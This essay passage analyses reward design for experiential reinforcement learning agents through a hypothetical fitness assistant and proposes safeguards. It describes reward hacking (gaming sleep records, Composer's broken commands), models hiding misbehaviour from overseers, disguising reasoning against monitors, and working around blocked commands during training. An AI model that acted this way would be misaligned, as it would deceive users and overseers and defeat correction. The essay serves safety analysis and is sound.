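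The ratings contain little information because they are nearly all the same, not because there are only 13 of them. Thirteen ratings on a five-point scale have over a billion possible patterns (5¹³), which is enough in principle to pick out one reward function from a huge set. Daily ratings might have been just as uniform. A more specific question would have helped much more. If the agent had asked whether anything hurt, it would have learned about the shin in week 9, 1,400 decisions before the fracture.

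The injury does eventually lower the reward, since people with fractured shins don't walk much. Suppose the user manages only 2,000 steps a day for eight weeks, while a gentler plan would have produced 8,000 a day from the start. The harder plan averages 10,000 over the 13 weeks before the injury, so it looks better at first. Its lead disappears a little over four weeks after the injury, and after 21 weeks it averages just under 7,000. An agent with a long enough horizon would therefore choose the gentler plan on steps alone, for the same reason that YouTube gained by demoting tabloid videos.

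That takes a very long horizon by the standards of feeds. If each later decision counts 1% less than the one before it (γ = 0.99), a result one week away has only 3% of its full weight. Giving half weight to a result 4,550 decisions away requires a γ of about 0.99985. An agent that learns from only one user also has to injure that user before it can learn that the plan was too hard, although it could have learned this in advance from the records of thousands of other users. If the injury were permanent, correcting the reward afterwards would not undo it.

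Weekly ratings handle other faults much better, or much worse:

| Fault | When the user notices | What happens to the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders at 5 a.m. | The same day | They drop within a week |
| Walks that crowd out seeing friends | After a month or two | They drift down, as they might in a bad month |
| An overuse injury | Week 13 | They stay high, then collapse |
| Poor nights go unrecorded | Perhaps never | Nothing |
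| The day before each rating is always easy | Perhaps never | They rise |

The unrecorded nights work like the broken commands that Cursor's Composer learned to issue. Suppose the reward uses average sleep over the nights the tracker records, and the user sleeps 7.5 hours on five nights and 5 hours on two, for an average of 6.8 hours. If the agent suggests charging the tracker on the two short nights, the average rises to 7.5 even though the user hasn't slept any longer. The user's ratings also wouldn't reveal harm to anyone else, such as a neighbour kept awake by late-night treadmill sessions.

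Researchers have tested much simpler systems of this kind for years. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes a reinforcement learning app that suggests physical activity. Seven of its first eight users took more steps in the half hour after its decision times than they had in comparable periods during a week without suggestions, and the average gain across all eight was 125 steps. The comparison had no control group, and half an hour is far too short to reveal an overuse injury. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) aims to help people stay active over the long term, using Fitbit data and daily check-ins.

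*NudgeRank* (2024) reports a much larger trial, which sent daily prompts to 84,764 randomly selected users of a health app. These users took 6.17% more steps than users who got no prompts. People who opened at least three prompts walked 78% more than those who opened none, but mostly because active people open more prompts. An agent that learned from the second comparison would greatly overestimate its effect. Users rated only about 14% of the prompts they opened. The trial lasted 12 weeks, so it would have ended a week before the injury in the example.

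### The case for gradual correction

Silver and Sutton's argument works if corrections arrive faster than serious harm builds up, even if the first rating misses some faults. There are several reasons to think agents could do better at this than platforms.

Much of the delay at platforms came from people, whereas an automatic outer loop could change a weight like the one on Facebook's angry reaction overnight, without managers' approval. Companies can also act quickly when a fault is obvious and embarrassing, as OpenAI did within days of releasing the flattering GPT-4o update.

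An agent might also improve before anyone changes its reward. Silver and Sutton suggest that it could recognize when it is causing concern or distress and adapt. They also want agents to have a world model, which predicts the results of an action. A health assistant's model would predict the user's future heart rate and what the user is likely to say. With a good model, the assistant could drop the harder walking plan because it expected the user to report a fractured shin.

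Laboratory evidence supports part of this. When developers train a language model against a fixed model of human preferences, the true quality of its answers improves at first but often gets worse later, even as the score from the preference model keeps rising. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) calls this overoptimization. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that it tends to shrink if developers repeatedly retrain the preference model on new feedback.

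*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a formula for the benefit. Let d be the distance that training moves the model from its starting point. With a single preference model, the true score is d(α − β log d), where α is the initial gain per unit of distance and β is how quickly overoptimization erodes it. If developers divide the distance into k equal stretches and retrain the preference model before each one, every stretch contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)). Adding up all k stretches gives

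R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.5 and d = 10 (invented values), one preference model gives a score of −1.5, worse than no training. Two give 2.0, four give 5.4 and eight give 8.9. Each doubling adds the same amount, so each further update helps less. The formula assumes constant α and β, and it must break down when the stretches become very short. Retraining also doesn't affect losses that are part of α, such as those that occur because the highest score is usually an overestimate.

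Very sparse feedback can be enough if the learner can work out what went wrong. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), language models attempted small tasks and received one bit of feedback per attempt, indicating danger or no danger. They then reflected on the results. After three rounds of three attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically triggered no warnings in any of five environments, and Gemini 3 Flash triggered none in four of them. Reasoning without the danger signal didn't make the models safer.

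The weakness of this evidence is that it comes from cases where the new feedback shows the fault. The danger signal arrived at the end of the attempt that caused it, whereas the fitness agent could have retrained on all of its first 13 ratings without learning about the shin. The study of repeated retraining also found that restarting from the original model was the robust approach, but an agent that keeps learning for years is designed not to restart. The other methods in the study often failed to recover from early overoptimization.

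### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes agrees with Silver and Sutton that reinforcement learning is likely to be central to future AI. He thinks they have no workable plan for making agents trained this way safe, and more frequent ratings wouldn't change his mind.

He accepts that developers can fix many faults by running an agent, noticing what goes wrong, changing the reward and running it again. He calls this "the usual agent debugging loop", which is more or less Silver and Sutton's outer loop. The loop works as long as the agent can't interfere with it. A more capable agent can foresee that people will correct it if they notice what it is doing. It may then get more reward by hiding the behaviour, misleading the user or preventing the correction than by stopping. Since the loop removes the faults people catch, a growing share of the remaining faults are ones they miss.

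Byrnes thinks choosing better signals doesn't solve this. He expects an agent trained to raise someone's satisfaction ratings to be callously indifferent to that person by default. It would help as long as helping was the best way to get good ratings, but would turn to manipulation if that began to work better. An agent rewarded on any weighting of heart rate, sleep and steps could do the same.

*Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog post sympathetic to Silver and Sutton's general direction, also notes that adaptation can make things worse. An agent that can recognize human concern could use the same ability to learn when someone is monitoring it and which actions lead people to intervene. The post adds that Silver and Sutton don't explain how their two-level process would decide between conflicting signals.

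The history of feeds can't settle this dispute, since no ranker is known to have hidden its behaviour from its engineers. Language models provide some evidence on both sides. METR reports that in some of the incidents OpenAI shared with it, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour, but it would be more worried by a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. If Byrnes is right, a drop in visible faults could mean either that training had corrected the faults or that the model had learned to hide them.

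Byrnes's argument depends heavily on the kind of agent, and he is thinking of systems whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. Today's language models learn most of their habits from human text, and developers then adjust them with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning. In 2025, Byrnes guessed that companies would soon fix these models' open dishonesty, because visible lying is easy to penalize. METR's results a year later suggest that even this has been harder than he expected. An experiential agent that started as a language model would begin with many ordinary human habits, which might make it easier to correct, but years of learning from reward could wear those habits away.

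### Five predictions

The comparison with feeds suggests several results that developers could check once such agents are in use:

1. Suppose the reward skips periods without a reading, and the agent can influence when readings happen. Readings will then go missing more often on bad days than they do for users who follow a fixed plan. If the two groups lose the same share of readings on bad days after six months, the prediction is wrong.
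2. If the reward includes predicted satisfaction, the predictions will rise faster than the answers of randomly chosen users whose responses stay out of training. Retraining the predictor should narrow the gap, but by less each time.
3. If weekly ratings are the only feedback, most faults that bother users within a week will disappear within a few months. Faults that don't affect ratings will last until someone finds them another way. Researchers could test this by planting both kinds in a simulation.
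4. If one version of an agent can edit the records behind its reward and an otherwise identical version can't, the first will report better results without achieving them. The difference should be largest for goals that honest work can't reach.
5. If agents learn from many users' records, those that plan over six months will cause fewer overuse injuries than those that plan over two weeks. They will also do more to shift what their users ask for towards goals that are easy to meet.

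The last prediction partly favours Silver and Sutton. If long-horizon agents caused fewer injuries and didn't change what people wanted, that would be strong evidence that the platforms' record is too pessimistic a guide to these agents.

### Safeguards

Platforms learned the most from feedback when users didn't control its timing. For an agent with a single user, this means asking the user about randomly chosen decisions at random times. If the user always gives a rating on Sunday, the agent has an incentive to make Saturdays easy. Asking more often also helps. If 2% of the agent's decisions are bad, asking about one random decision a week for 13 weeks has a 23% chance of including at least one bad decision, while asking about one a day has an 84% chance. Users who skip most questions will still be a problem, as they were for Kuaishou.

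Developers should also keep some measures out of the reward, because adding a measure to the reward can destroy its value as a check. Cursor noticed through this kind of separate monitoring that Composer was avoiding edits. Rogero describes research in which developers built a monitor of models' written reasoning into the training signal, and the models learned to disguise their reasoning while continuing to cheat. The developer of a fitness agent could train it on users' reports of soreness and separately have a physiotherapist examine a sample of users. If the developer then picks whichever of 50 versions does best in the examinations, those results also become a target, though the agent is optimized for them much more slowly than for the reward.

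Holdout groups can reveal harm that no single user could trace to the agent. Suppose 2% of people on an ordinary walking plan get an overuse injury within six months, compared with 3% of people using the agent. A developer would need about 3,800 people in each group for the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large developer could easily manage this if it kept the groups separate for the full six months.

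Finally, an agent needs some limits that good feedback can't override. YouTube reached this conclusion about false videos that viewers found satisfying. For a fitness agent, the limits might be a maximum weekly increase in distance, a mandatory pause when the user reports pain, and no access to the tracker's stored data. These have to be limits rather than penalties in the reward. Facebook halved the scores of harmful posts, but some scored so high that halving made no difference. Similarly, a 3-point penalty for exceeding the distance limit won't stop an agent that gains 4 points by exceeding it.

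Such limits are a form of human prejudgement, so they have the drawback that Silver and Sutton warn about. A cap on distance will hold back some users who could safely do more. People should be able to raise the cap when the evidence supports it, but the agent shouldn't, even if its user gives five stars to every week of harder training. Enforcement also has to be outside the agent's control. According to Rogero, when one company blocked certain GitHub commands during training, its agents tried to get around the block with other commands.
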